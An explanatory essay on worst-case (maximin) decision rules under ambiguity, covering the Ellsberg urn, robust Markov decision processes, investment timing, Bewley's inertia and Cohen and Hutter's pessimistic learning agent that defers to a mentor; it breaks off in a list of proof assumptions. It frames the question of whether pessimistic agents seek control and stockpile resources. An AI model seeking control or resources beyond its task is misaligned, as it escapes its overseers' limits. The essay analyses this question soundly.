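# Does worst-case planning lead agents to hedge drastically, seek control and stockpile resources?

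## What it means to plan against the worst case

Maximin planning lets an agent make decisions without trusting any single model of the world. The agent keeps a set of models that it cannot rule out. For each plan, it calculates the average outcome under the model that is worst for that plan, then picks the plan whose worst-case average is highest. The statistician Abraham Wald called a rule of this kind reasonable in 1950, and economists, control engineers and operations researchers have built on it since. It also appeals to people who design automated systems, because pessimism seems likely to make a machine careful. Sometimes it does, but sometimes the pessimistic agent is the one that uses and takes the most resources.

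An agent runs a factory and buys an essential part from one supplier. It forecasts a 5 per cent chance that the supplier will fail this year, but has little faith in the forecast. It can carry on as before, insure against the loss, or buy the supplier and make the part itself. The profits below are invented for illustration.

| Choice | Supplier delivers | Supplier fails | Average if failure has a 5% chance | Average if failure has a 30% chance |
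|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 20 | 96 | 76 |
| Insure | 90 | 70 | 89 | 84 |
| Buy the supplier | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

An agent that believed the forecast would carry on. A maximin agent that cannot rule out any failure rate up to 30 per cent would insure, since 84 is the best figure in the last column. If that upper limit were above 60 per cent, it would buy the supplier, giving up 18 of the 96 that it expects on its own best guess. If the limit were below about 17 per cent, it would carry on, just as the agent that believes the forecast does. In all of these cases the agent wants only profit, and the only difference is the range of models it considers.

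Economists speak of *risk* when the odds are known, as with a fair die, and of *ambiguity* when it is unclear which odds are right. A planner's *ambiguity set* is the collection of models it refuses to rule out, and its *reference model* is its single best guess (here, the 5 per cent forecast). The planner can imagine an *adversary* who sees its plan and then picks the model in the set that is worst for that plan. Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, call theirs an "evil agent" who is "just a metaphor for the planner's cautionary behavior".

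### Maximin expected utility and the Ellsberg urn

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard form, in a working paper that economists usually cite in its published version of 1989. The planner gives each act *f* the value

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP$$

and prefers the act with the higher value. Here *u* is the planner's utility function, *C* is the ambiguity set, and the integral is the expected utility of *f* under one particular probability distribution *P*. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser is the special case in which *C* contains a single distribution.

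Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions must choose as if by their rule, and that unless the person is indifferent between everything, those choices determine the set *C* uniquely. Three of the conditions are routine (consistent ranking, continuity, and preferring an act that does better in every state of the world). The new one, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two acts with the same sure thing does not reverse their ranking. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, requires that if the person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

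They start from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Each of two urns holds 100 balls, red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. A person wins 100 dollars for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on A than on B. No single probability of drawing black from B can account for this. Someone who would rather bet on black from A than on black from B must think that black has less than an even chance in B. The same reasoning applies to red, but the two chances have to add up to one.

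Maximin accounts for this. Suppose the person's ambiguity set for urn B runs from 30 black balls to 70. The worst model for a bet on black has 30 black balls, and the worst model for a bet on red has 70. Maximin therefore values either bet on urn B at a 30 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 50 per cent for urn A. The adversary can use a different model against each bet because it moves after seeing the plan.

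Risk aversion, the dislike of gambles with known odds, cannot explain a preference for one urn over the other. Economists represent it by a curved utility function for money, and because both urns offer the same two prizes, 100 dollars or nothing, the curvature does not favour either urn. An agent may also be neutral towards risk and still avoid ambiguity. Giordani and Söderlind describe a risk-neutral firm considering an investment that pays off in one state of the world and loses money otherwise. If the firm knows only that the chance of the good state lies between a low and a high figure, maximin makes it act as if the low figure were correct. An observer might think the firm is risk-averse, but would have to assume that its risk aversion changes with how much it knows.

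The urn example also shows why maximin planners hedge. Suppose the person tosses a fair coin and bets on black if it lands heads and on red if it lands tails. The chance of winning is now one half, whatever urn B contains. Each bet alone has a worst-case chance of 30 per cent, but the coin raises this to 50 because no single model is bad for both bets. A maximin planner would therefore pay to use the coin, while a planner with one firm probability would never gain from it.

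So far, the worst case has meant the worst *expected value* over a set of models. A cruder rule, often given the same name, compares the worst *outcome* of each option and ignores probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) illustrates it with an example from Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either 100 dollars or a bullet, and the other brings either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. The cruder rule favours the second option, which seems right until we learn that the chance of the bullet is one in ten million. In the plant example, the cruder rule compares worst outcomes of 20, 70 and 78 and recommends buying the supplier, however reliable it is. Maximin expected utility recommends carrying on unless the highest possible failure rate is about 17 per cent or more.

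The two rules agree when the ambiguity set includes a model in which the worst outcome is certain. Sunstein similarly distinguishes bounded uncertainty, where a probability lies somewhere in a known band, from "pure" uncertainty, where nothing limits it. The plan therefore depends heavily on which models the planner excludes from the set. Gardiner wants only credible threats to count. Sunstein also reviews the philosopher John Rawls's defence of the outcome rule. Rawls thought the rule suitable only where probabilities are unavailable, the chooser cares little for gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options have outcomes one can hardly accept. The second condition does not clearly hold for a plant that could earn 100 but settles for a guaranteed 78.

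### Two softer forms

Maximin has a hard edge, since a model is either in the set with full force or out of it. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a gentler version from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to work tolerably when the model of the machine is wrong. Giordani and Söderlind's illustration is a rocket that should land close to its target even if its equations of motion are off, rather than hit the target exactly if they are right and go astray if they are not. In the *multiplier* form the adversary may adopt any model at all, but pays for moving away from the reference model:

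$$\min_{m\ge 0}\ \sum_i \pi_i m_i\left[u(c_i)+\theta\log m_i\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\pi_i m_i=1$$

The reference model gives state *i* the probability π<sub>i</sub>, the adversary multiplies that probability by m<sub>i</sub>, and θ sets how heavily the adversary is penalised for distorting the model. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online economics lecture, derives the adversary's best reply, which is to make m<sub>i</sub> proportional to exp(−u<sub>i</sub>/θ), where u<sub>i</sub> is the plan's utility in state *i*. This shifts probability towards the bad states, and the plan's value is then −θ log Σ π<sub>i</sub> exp(−u<sub>i</sub>/θ). A low θ means the planner deeply distrusts the reference model, and as θ grows without limit the planner becomes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

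In the plant, with utility equal to profit and θ set at 20, carrying on is worth about 74, buying the supplier 78 and insurance 88. The adversary raises the chance of failure from 5 per cent to 74 per cent if the agent carries on, but only to about 13 per cent if the agent insures, because an insured plant loses little when the supplier fails. Since the worst-case probability depends on the plan, the agent has no single belief about how likely failure is. At θ = 100 the agent carries on, which is worth 94, against 89 for insurance.

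Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, connect such penalties to maximin expected utility. A version closer to maximin limits how much the adversary can distort the model, instead of penalizing distortion. The limit is set in units of relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The economist Kenneth Kasa sets it so that agents hedge only against models that could plausibly have generated the data they have seen. For the penalty version, known as the multiplier form, QuantEcon's lecture derives the same formula for an agent that has no doubts about its model but has an extra dislike of risk, so an observer cannot tell from such choices alone which kind of agent made them.

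Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, which *Econometrica* published in 2005, let the planner hold beliefs about the models themselves:

$$V(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,u(f)\big)$$

The planner computes the expected utility of *f* under each model π, applies a function φ to each result, and averages over the models with weights μ. If φ is a straight line, this is plain expected utility. If φ is concave (it bends downwards), the planner dislikes plans whose expected utility varies from model to model. Suppose urn B is equally likely to hold 30 black balls or 70, the prize is worth 100 units of utility, and φ is the square root. The planner then values a bet on black as much as a sure 47.9 units, which is a little below the 50 for urn A and far above the 30 under maximin. Klibanoff and colleagues treat maximin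 over a given set of models as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

In the maximin formula, a larger set *C* may mean that the agent knows less or that it dislikes ignorance more, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two. So when a theorist enlarges the set and finds that the agent now saves more or insures more heavily, either could be the cause. This problem affects almost everything economists have written about pessimistic agents. The smooth model was designed to avoid it by representing the agent's knowledge with μ and its attitude to ignorance with φ.

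### Planning over many steps

The plant does not face its supplier once. It faces it every month, and what it does this month alters its position next month. A *Markov decision process* is the usual model of such a problem: at each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a *robust* Markov decision process the adversary picks those probabilities, within limits. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out at about the same time how to solve it, and both published full versions in 2005. The value of being in state *s* satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

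$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \inf_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[r(s,a,s')+\lambda V(s')\right]$$

For each action *a*, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities from the set P(s,a) that minimize the immediate reward *r* plus the future value discounted by λ. The agent then picks the action with the highest worst-case value. Without the adversary's step, this is the ordinary Bellman equation of dynamic programming. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that for well-chosen sets, the extra step adds almost no computation.

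Iyengar builds the sets from data. He takes the observed frequencies as the reference model and includes every distribution within a certain relative entropy of it, a distance that shrinks as observations accumulate. With his method, at 95 per cent confidence, one failure in twenty deliveries means the plant cannot rule out failure rates up to about 17 per cent, which is where insurance becomes worth buying. The 17 per cent figure is rough because the method relies on a large-sample approximation. With ten failures in two hundred deliveries, the highest rate the plant cannot rule out falls to about 8 per cent, and it carries on without insurance. Iyengar also simulated problems in which the agent must choose at each step between stopping and continuing. The robust policy gave up about 15 per cent of the available value if the reference model was right, but did more than two and a half times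 as well as the ordinary policy in the worst case. He suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states. He calls these experiments preliminary, but they count against the idea that a worst-case planner behaves strangely everywhere.

The equation works only if the ambiguity has a property called *rectangularity*, which means that the adversary can choose afresh at every state and step, without its earlier choices limiting its later ones. Iyengar gives an example where this assumption is wrong. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent learns first whether it is green and only afterwards its exact colour. Both stages involve the same urn, so the same number of blue balls should apply to both, but rectangularity lets the adversary use a different number for each. If the chance of blue may lie anywhere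 between one sixth and one half, the adversary can push the chance of red down to 0.2. The planner then guards against a value it knows is wrong, since the chance of red is exactly one third.

Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish an adversary that fixes its transition probabilities from one that may vary them at every step. Confidence sets are easier to justify for the fixed adversary, but that problem is hard to solve over a finite horizon, so they solve the varying case, which is more pessimistic. In the infinite-horizon discounted problem, allowing the variation adds no pessimism, because an adversary that must choose one failure rate permanently will choose the worst. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) also examines how such formulations relate. The robust policy depends only on the current state, so after ten years of punctual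 deliveries the plant's agent is as cautious as it was on the first day, unless someone re-estimates the set of transition probabilities.

### Passivity, drastic action and two intuitions

The *default* is what happens if the agent does nothing new, such as carrying on, waiting, or deferring to a human. An agent is *passive* when it stays with the default. A *drastic action* is a costly, hard-to-reverse departure from the default that reduces the agent's exposure to what it cannot predict. For the plant, carrying on is passive and buying the supplier is drastic. A one-year insurance policy falls in between, since it costs money but lapses. These labels don't describe how safe an action is. The default can be the most dangerous option, and it may leave the agent exposed to everything it is uncertain about.

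Many people expect pessimists to avoid acting. They reason that the worst case of a new venture is usually dreadful, so an agent that takes it seriously will decline. Giordani and Söderlind's firm is an example, since it judges the investment by the lowest plausible chance of success and may well keep its money. Regulators have a defensible version of the same caution. Sunstein cites guidance, in force until 2023, in which the US government suggested that federal agencies defer a decision until better data arrived, while acknowledging that delay has costs.

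Others expect an agent that dwells on the worst that could happen to give up almost anything to make it impossible, and to stockpile, over-insure and take control of whatever it cannot forecast. Sunstein describes how maximin reasoning can lead to "elaborate steps to combat potentially horrific risks", and objects that such steps may be very costly or create uncertain risks of their own. Giordani and Söderlind also give an example of a stronger response, in which a central bank that doubts its model becomes more aggressive in the standard model of monetary policy that they solve.

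The firm and the central bank follow the same rule, so the rule alone does not determine whether a pessimist holds back. That depends on which option's value changes most when the model changes. The plant's agent buys the supplier because it has doubts about the supplier. If the agent trusted the supplier but doubted its own ability to run the business, the same rule would lead it not to buy.

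## Which option carries the uncertainty

Suppose an agent stores a chemical in an old tank. It can leave the chemical there, which is the default, or pay *k* to move it to a new tank. A leak from either tank costs *L*. The old tank leaks this year with probability *h* and the new one with probability *g*, so the agent expects to lose *hL* if it waits and *k* + *gL* if it moves the chemical. A risk-neutral agent that trusts its estimates moves the chemical when (*h* − *g*)*L* is greater than *k*.

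A maximin agent uses the worst leak probability for each tank instead. Write *h̄* and *ḡ* for the highest leak probabilities that it cannot rule out for the old tank and the new one. It moves the chemical when

$$(\bar h-\bar g)\,L>k$$

The table uses invented figures, with a leak costing 100 and the move costing 2.

| Old tank's leak probability | New tank's leak probability | Worst expected loss from waiting | Worst expected loss from moving | Choice |
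|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2 | 3 | Wait |
| Up to 5% | 1% | 5 | 3 | Move |
| Up to 5% | Up to 5% | 5 | 7 | Wait |
| 2% | Up to 5% | 2 | 7 | Wait |

Doubt about the old tank makes the agent act, but doubt about the new one makes it wait again. It acts only if the highest leak probability for the old tank exceeds the highest for the new one by more than *k*/*L*, which is 2 percentage points here. If doubt raises both probabilities equally, from 2 and 1 per cent to 5 and 4, the agent goes on waiting. If the two leaks would cause different losses, the agent multiplies each probability by its own loss before comparing them, so a slight doubt about a very large loss can outweigh a serious doubt about a small one.

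Pessimism makes an agent cautious, as is commonly believed, when the agent understands the default better than the alternatives. It often does, because it has lived with the default and has records of it. For the same reason, an investor who dislikes ambiguity may decline to trade an unfamiliar asset. But sometimes the agent has less evidence about the default. For example, nobody may have inspected an old tank for thirty years, while thousands of the new kind are in service. More pessimism then makes the agent more willing to pay to replace the tank. An agent that spends resources to take control of its surroundings makes the same comparison over many steps.

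Maximin judges each option by that option's own worst model, so the agent can compare worst cases that cannot both be true. Suppose it knows that only one tank can be bad. Either the old tank leaks with probability 5 per cent and the new one with 1 per cent, or the old one leaks with 2 per cent and the new one with 5. The worst expected losses are still 5 for waiting and 7 for moving, so the agent waits, even though no model in its set gives both tanks a 5 per cent chance of leaking. If it can move part of the chemical, and the costs and losses scale with the amount, it does better by moving three sevenths, which gives an expected loss of about 4.1 under either model. This is the same kind of hedge as the coin in the urn example. Splitting the chemical would not help if both tanks could be bad at once.

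An agent may also distrust every part of its reference model equally. Economists often build the ambiguity set by *contamination*, giving the reference model a weight of 1 − ε and letting the adversary choose any distribution for the remaining ε. For the tanks, this shrinks the gap between the highest leak probabilities to (1 − ε)(*h* − *g*). Suppose the reference model puts the old tank at 4 per cent and the new one at 1. If the agent trusts these figures, it moves the chemical, since the gap of 3 points is more than the 2 it needs. With ε at 0.4, the gap falls to 1.8 points and the agent leaves the chemical where it is. The cost of moving is certain, but the benefit depends on the reference model being right about which tank is safer, so general distrust makes the agent less willing to move the chemical.

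### Doubtful diagnoses and doubtful treatments

Economists have found the same reversal in doctors' treatment decisions. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013), in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, studied two classic problems. In the first, the doctor does not know whether the patient is ill, and treatment helps an ill patient but harms a healthy one. In the second, the doctor knows that the patient is ill but not whether the treatment will work. Dislike of ambiguity makes the doctor more inclined to treat in the first problem and less inclined in the second.

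Some invented health scores show why. An untreated patient scores 100 if healthy and 20 if ill, while a treated patient scores 90 if healthy and 60 if ill. Treatment gives the higher average when the chance of illness is above 20 per cent. A doctor who puts the chance at 10 per cent does not treat the patient, because the average is 92 without treatment and 87 with it. If the doctor cannot rule out a chance as high as 30 per cent, the worst averages are 76 without treatment and 81 with it, so a doctor using maximin treats the patient.

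Now suppose the patient is certainly ill and will have a health score of 50 if untreated. Treatment gives 80 if it succeeds and 30 if it fails. With a failure rate of 40 per cent, treatment gives an average of 60, so the doctor treats the patient. If the rate may be as high as 70 per cent, the worst-case average is 45, so the doctor does not.

Berger and colleagues used the smooth model of ambiguity. A companion note, *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility*, extends their results to maximin and to two milder rules. One of these gives a weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best, so the doctor acts as if the chance of illness lay between its highest and lowest possible values. If that chance could be anything from 5 to 30 per cent in the example above, the doctor would treat once α passed 0.6. The extreme pessimism of maximin therefore affects the size of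 the effect but not its direction.

In the diagnosis problem the ambiguity affects both options, because the chance of illness matters whether or not the doctor treats. The highest possible chance, 30 per cent, is the worst for both, so a maximin doctor chooses exactly like one who believes that figure. Ambiguity favours treatment because each extra percentage point lowers the untreated patient's health by 0.8 points and the treated patient's by only 0.3. An option can therefore count as the uncertain one even when every option depends on the same unknown number, as long as it loses more than the others as that number gets worse.

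A doctor can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* concludes that an ambiguous chance of disease makes testing more attractive if the doctor would otherwise not treat, and less attractive if the doctor would otherwise treat. We would expect this from the scores above, because a test is a step towards treatment in the first case and away from it in the second. So we can't say whether a pessimistic doctor will order more tests unless we know whether that doctor would otherwise treat.

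### Ending a search and beginning a project

A worker looking for a job and a firm planning a factory can both put off the decision, so each has to work out what waiting is worth. The economists Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki studied both problems and got opposite answers.

In *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty* (2001; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2004 under a slightly different title), Nishimura and Ozaki considered an unemployed worker deciding when to accept a wage offer. The lowest wage the worker will accept is the *reservation wage*. More risk, meaning a wider spread of offers around the same average, raises the reservation wage because the worker can refuse the worse offers and wait for the better ones. More ambiguity lowers it because a worker who doubts that good offers will come is more willing to accept the current one.

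In Nishimura and Ozaki's *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002, published 2007), a firm owns a patent and must decide when to build the factory that will use it. It cannot recover the cost of the factory. In the two-period version, next year brings either a boom or a slump. If the firm builds now, it earns this year's profit but is stuck with the factory in a slump. If it waits, it builds only in a boom.

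In an invented example that uses Nishimura and Ozaki's formulas and ignores interest, a factory costs 100 and earns 35 this year, then 180 in a boom or 40 in a slump. If the chance of a boom is one half, building now is worth 45 and waiting is worth 40, so the firm builds. If the chance may be as low as 30 per cent, building now is worth 17 in the worst case and waiting is worth 24, so the firm waits. Ambiguity lowers the value of both plans, but it lowers the value of building now by more, because a firm that has built earns 140 less in a slump than in a boom, while a firm that has waited makes only 80 less.

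In their full model, profits grow at an uncertain rate and the firm plans for the lowest growth rate it cannot rule out. Suppose a factory costs 100, the discount rate is 10 per cent, expected growth is 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent. A firm that trusts these figures builds once the patent's profits would reach about 13.6 a year, which makes the completed project worth 226. A firm that cannot rule out zero growth builds at about 15.6 a year, when it values the project at 156. The pessimistic firm therefore needs more profit before it will build. It can seem bolder because it accepts a lower project value, but it has also marked down its valuation of every project.

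Nishimura and Ozaki explain that accepting a job ends a worker's uncertainty about wages, so dislike of ambiguity shortens the search. The same dislike delays a firm's investment in a factory, because building it exposes the firm to uncertain profits. They assume the job is secure, however. If the employer might close or cut wages, accepting would also expose the worker to uncertainty, and the worker might search for longer.

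### Why irreversibility does not settle the matter

Both problems involve a decision that the agent can make at any time but cannot undo. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004 working paper; published in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* in 2011) puts them into one framework. In each period, a risk-neutral maximin agent either continues and faces the same choice next period, or stops for good and collects a payoff. If the only ambiguity is about what will happen while the agent continues, a larger ambiguity set makes it stop earlier. If the payoff becomes more ambiguous while the ambiguity about continuing stays the same, the agent stops later. When both change, it may stop earlier or later.

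Their numerical example shows the first effect. An investor can pay 145 for a project whose value starts at 100 and rises or falls by half in each of two periods. To this investor, a gain next period is worth only a fifth as much today. Suppose the value has risen once, to 150. Investing now gains 5, while waiting gives a chance that the value rises to 225, for a gain of 80. If that chance is one half, waiting is worth 8, and the investor waits. If the chance may be as low as one quarter, an investor who plans for the worst case values waiting at only 4 and takes the 5, so the more pessimistic investor commits earlier.

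In that example the investor receives a known value on investing. Miao and Wang also solve the case where the project then produces uncertain profits, using the contamination set described above. The next table applies their formulas for the two cases to invented figures. Each month a new number between 0 and 100 comes up, with every value equally likely under the reference model, and a gain next month is worth 0.9 of a gain now. In the first case the agent pays 50 and receives that month's number as a single payment. In the second it pays 480 and receives that month's number and every later one as profit.

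| Weight ε on the adversary | Lowest number at which the agent pays 50 for one known payment | Lowest number at which the agent pays 480 for the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 70 | Never pays |
| 1 | 50 | Never pays |

Distrust makes the agent accept a lower single payment but hold out for a much better stream, and once ε passes about 0.16 it refuses every stream. The effect on the stream is larger here because distrust lowers the forecast for every future month, whereas for the single payment it lowers only the agent's expectation of a better offer later.

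The same reasoning applies to closing a business, where continuing is the default and leaving is the drastic step. A firm leaves earlier if it is uncertain about the future of its industry but knows what it will get for its assets, and later if it is uncertain about their resale value or about the new business it would enter. Miao and Wang suggest that ambiguity might help explain why many information-technology firms closed so quickly in the years before their paper, but they don't test this.

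Some evidence comes from stock options. Izhakian and Yermack (2014), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, estimated the ambiguity executives face and compared its effect with that of volatility, the usual measure of risk. Volatility led executives to hold their options longer, while ambiguity made them more likely to exercise early. This fits the case in which only continuing is ambiguous, since an executive who exercises early gives up an uncertain future gain for a present one. But the finding depends on how well their estimate captures ambiguity, and it can't show that the executives were following maximin, because other forms of ambiguity aversion could produce the same pattern.

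An agent with firm beliefs has a reason to delay a step that it cannot undo, because bad news may arrive in time to stop it. Miao and Wang find that ambiguity always lowers the value of being able to wait. That value comes from the chance that things will turn out well, or that the agent will escape if they turn out badly, and a worst-case planner gives little weight to good chances. At ε = 1 the value of waiting disappears, and the agent pays 50 for any number above 50. Irreversibility restrains a pessimist when the step leads into something that it does not understand and cannot leave, but when the step leads out of such a situation, irreversibility may restrain it less than it would an agent with firm beliefs.

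Waiting may still be worthwhile if the agent can learn something in the meantime. In the worked cases above, the firm and the investor see how events turn out, but their ambiguity sets never shrink, so the models leave out this reason for delay. The tank example shows that a maximin agent may not value learning. Suppose the old tank's leak probability is between 2 and 5 per cent, the new tank's is 1 per cent, and an inspector offers to find the old tank's exact figure before the agent decides. An expected-value agent that thought 2 and 5 per cent equally likely would pay up to 0.5 for the inspection. The maximin agent would pay nothing, because in its worst case the inspector reports 5 per cent and it moves the chemical, as it would have without the report. If it knew instead that only one of the tanks could be bad, as in the earlier example, and had to move all of the chemical or none, it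 would pay up to 2 to find out which.

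## When unfamiliar actions look worst: inertia and deferring to a mentor

An investor who owns no shares in a company is unaffected when the company's fortunes change. An investor who buys shares can lose money if the company does badly, and one who bets against them can lose money if it does well, so both alternatives carry ambiguity that the default does not. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, showed that an ambiguity-averse investor who starts with no shares stays out of the market over a range of prices.

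### The prices at which nobody trades

Suppose a share will pay 3 if the company does well and 1 if it does badly. If *q* is the chance that it does well, the expected payoff is 1 + 2*q*. The investor cannot rule out any value of *q* between 40 and 70 per cent, so the expected payoff could be anything from 1.8 to 2.4. The investor can also sell short, which means taking the price *p* today and paying out whatever the share turns out to be worth. The worst-case expected gains are

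$$\text{buy: } 1.8-p\qquad\text{sell short: } p-2.4\qquad\text{do nothing: } 0$$

The investor buys if the price is below 1.8, sells short if it is above 2.4, and does nothing in between. At a price of 2, buying loses 0.2 in the worst case and selling short loses 0.4. This no-trade range exists because the worst-case *q* is 40 per cent for a buyer and 70 per cent for a short-seller, just as the worst-case urn differs between bets in Ellsberg's example. An investor who firmly believed that *q* was 55 per cent would value the share at 2.1, buy at any lower price and sell short at any higher one. In *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009) take these payoffs from Mukerji and Tallon. In an earlier working paper, Dow and Werlang (1988) showed that the no-trade range widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty. If *q* could lie anywhere from 30 to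 80 per cent, the range would be 1.6 to 2.6.

Risk aversion limits how much an investor buys, but it doesn't create a range of prices at which the investor won't trade. A risk-averse investor with firm beliefs still buys a little of any share whose expected payoff exceeds its price, because the risk on a tiny holding is negligible. For the maximin investor at a price of 2, the worst-case loss is 0.2 per share, however small the holding. The softer rules, the multiplier form and the smooth model, also produce no such range when the investor's other wealth is certain. On a tiny holding, the multiplier form's adversary gains almost nothing by distorting the model, so the investor values the share at its average payoff under the reference model. Under the smooth model, the investor averages the payoff over their beliefs about the models. Only the hard-edged ambiguity set makes the investor ignore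 small changes in price.

Dow and Werlang describe the investor's beliefs with numbers that need not add up to one. In the example, the investor gives the good outcome 0.4 and the bad one 0.3, and the missing 0.3 measures the ambiguity. Chateauneuf and Ventura proved that such an investor has a no-trade range exactly when the numbers for an event and its opposite never add up to more than one and the investor does not like risk for its own sake. They extended the result to assets that lose money, where it describes an insurer that covers a loss only for a premium above the highest expected loss it cannot rule out.

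The result assumes that the investor starts with wealth of known value. If the investor already owns one share, keeping it is worth 1.8 in the worst case, so the investor will sell for 1.85, even though the middle of the range is 2.1. Someone with the same beliefs and no share does nothing at that price. Maximin favours the position of known value in both cases, which means doing nothing only for the person who already holds that position.

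### Bewley's rule

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that does favour the starting position. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986), a person prefers one option to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every distribution in the ambiguity set. This leaves many pairs of options unranked. Bewley then assumes *inertia*, meaning that the person leaves the status quo only for an option they prefer to it.

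The table shows what three risk-neutral investors do when the share costs 2 and nobody may hold more than one.

| Starting position | Firm belief that *q* is 55% | Maximin, *q* from 40% to 70% | Bewley's rule, *q* from 40% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns no share | Buys one | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Owns one share | Keeps it | Sells it | Keeps it |

Bewley draws the same contrast. He notes that a person who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule may behave much like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser unless they start with the same utility in every state of the world.

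More ambiguity adds models to the set, which can only make Bewley's agent more passive, because an alternative has to beat the status quo under every model. Under Bewley's rule, the plant in the opening example stays uninsured however high the upper limit on the supplier's failure rate goes, because insurance is the worse choice at the best guess of 5 per cent. The maximin agent, by contrast, bought the supplier once the limit passed 60 per cent. If the plant already had insurance, Bewley's rule could lead it to stay insured, so two agents with identical beliefs may behave differently because they started from different positions.

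Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He says a person who cannot rank an alternative against the status quo could just as rationally choose the alternative. He also finds it hard to say what the status quo is for someone who plans a whole lifetime in advance. In one version of the assumption, the status quo is the plan the person had before an unforeseen option appeared. In another, the person foresees new options but plans to use them only where any plan that ignored them would be worse. In a looser version, the person makes rough plans and abandons them only when an improvement requires it.

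Anyone who gave a machine this rule would have to choose its status quo, and the rule would favor a bad choice as strongly as a good one. In the earlier tank example, the expected loss is between 2 and 5 for waiting and 3 for moving the chemical. Bewley's agent leaves the chemical in the old tank because moving is worse under one of its models.

### A learner that doubts what it has not tried

An agent can also become passive without anyone telling it what the status quo is. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a learning agent whose caution comes from its own experience. It begins with a countable set of *world-models*, each of which gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. These probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent gives every model some initial weight and updates the weights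 by Bayes' rule. The methods of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui need roughly accurate transition probabilities for every state. Cohen and Hutter object that an agent could get these only by visiting the failures it is meant to avoid.

At each step the agent adds world-models to its ambiguity set in order of current weight, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. It then finds the *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. A higher β means a larger set and a more pessimistic agent.

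In an invented example, an agent runs a chemical reactor and must commit to the usual setting, a new setting or a permanent shutdown. Each choice has a value from 0 to 1, which covers the agent's whole future.

| World-model | Weight | Usual setting | New setting | Shutdown | Joins the set when β reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 90% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Always in the set |
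| New setting causes an explosion | 6% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Usual setting bursts the vessel | 3% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| Shutdown causes an explosion | 1% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.99 |

The agent tries the new setting when β is 0.5, but when β is 0.93 it keeps the usual one, which is worth 0.7 in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter want this caution, and it tends to last. Each day at the usual setting lowers the weight of models in which that setting bursts the vessel. It gives no evidence against models in which the new setting causes an explosion, because the agent never tries that setting.

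To stop this caution from halting all progress, Cohen and Hutter give the agent a *mentor*, a human or a known-safe policy that can choose an action on its behalf. The agent holds beliefs about how the mentor behaves, as it does about the world. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and works out the value *X* of acting like that mentor in that world. It compares this with *Y*, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and defers if

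$$X>Y+Z\qquad\text{or}\qquad Y=0$$

where *Z* is random positive noise that the agent draws afresh each time. The noise makes deferring likelier when the mentor seems to have more to offer. If *Z* is uniform between 0 and 2, which is Cohen and Hutter's example, then *X* = 0.8 and *Y* = 0.5 give a 15 per cent chance of deferring. Values never exceed 1, so the chance can't pass one half unless *Y* is 0, in which case the agent always defers.

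The agent judges its own plans by the worst model in the set but judges the mentor by a model drawn at random. If the mentor does badly only in a model with 1 per cent of the weight, that model affects the decision to defer about one time in a hundred, but it could rule out one of the agent's own plans every time. The agent's readiness to defer therefore comes from both its pessimism and the deferral rule.

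### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Their performance theorem shows that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's policy. The chance of deferring also falls towards zero. The proof assumes that

- the true environment is one of the agent's world-models, and the mentor's real policy is one of its mentor-models;
- there are finitely many actions, observations and rewards, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future rewards;
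- every reward the agent actually receives is above some fixed positive amount, so that *Y* is 0 only finitely often.

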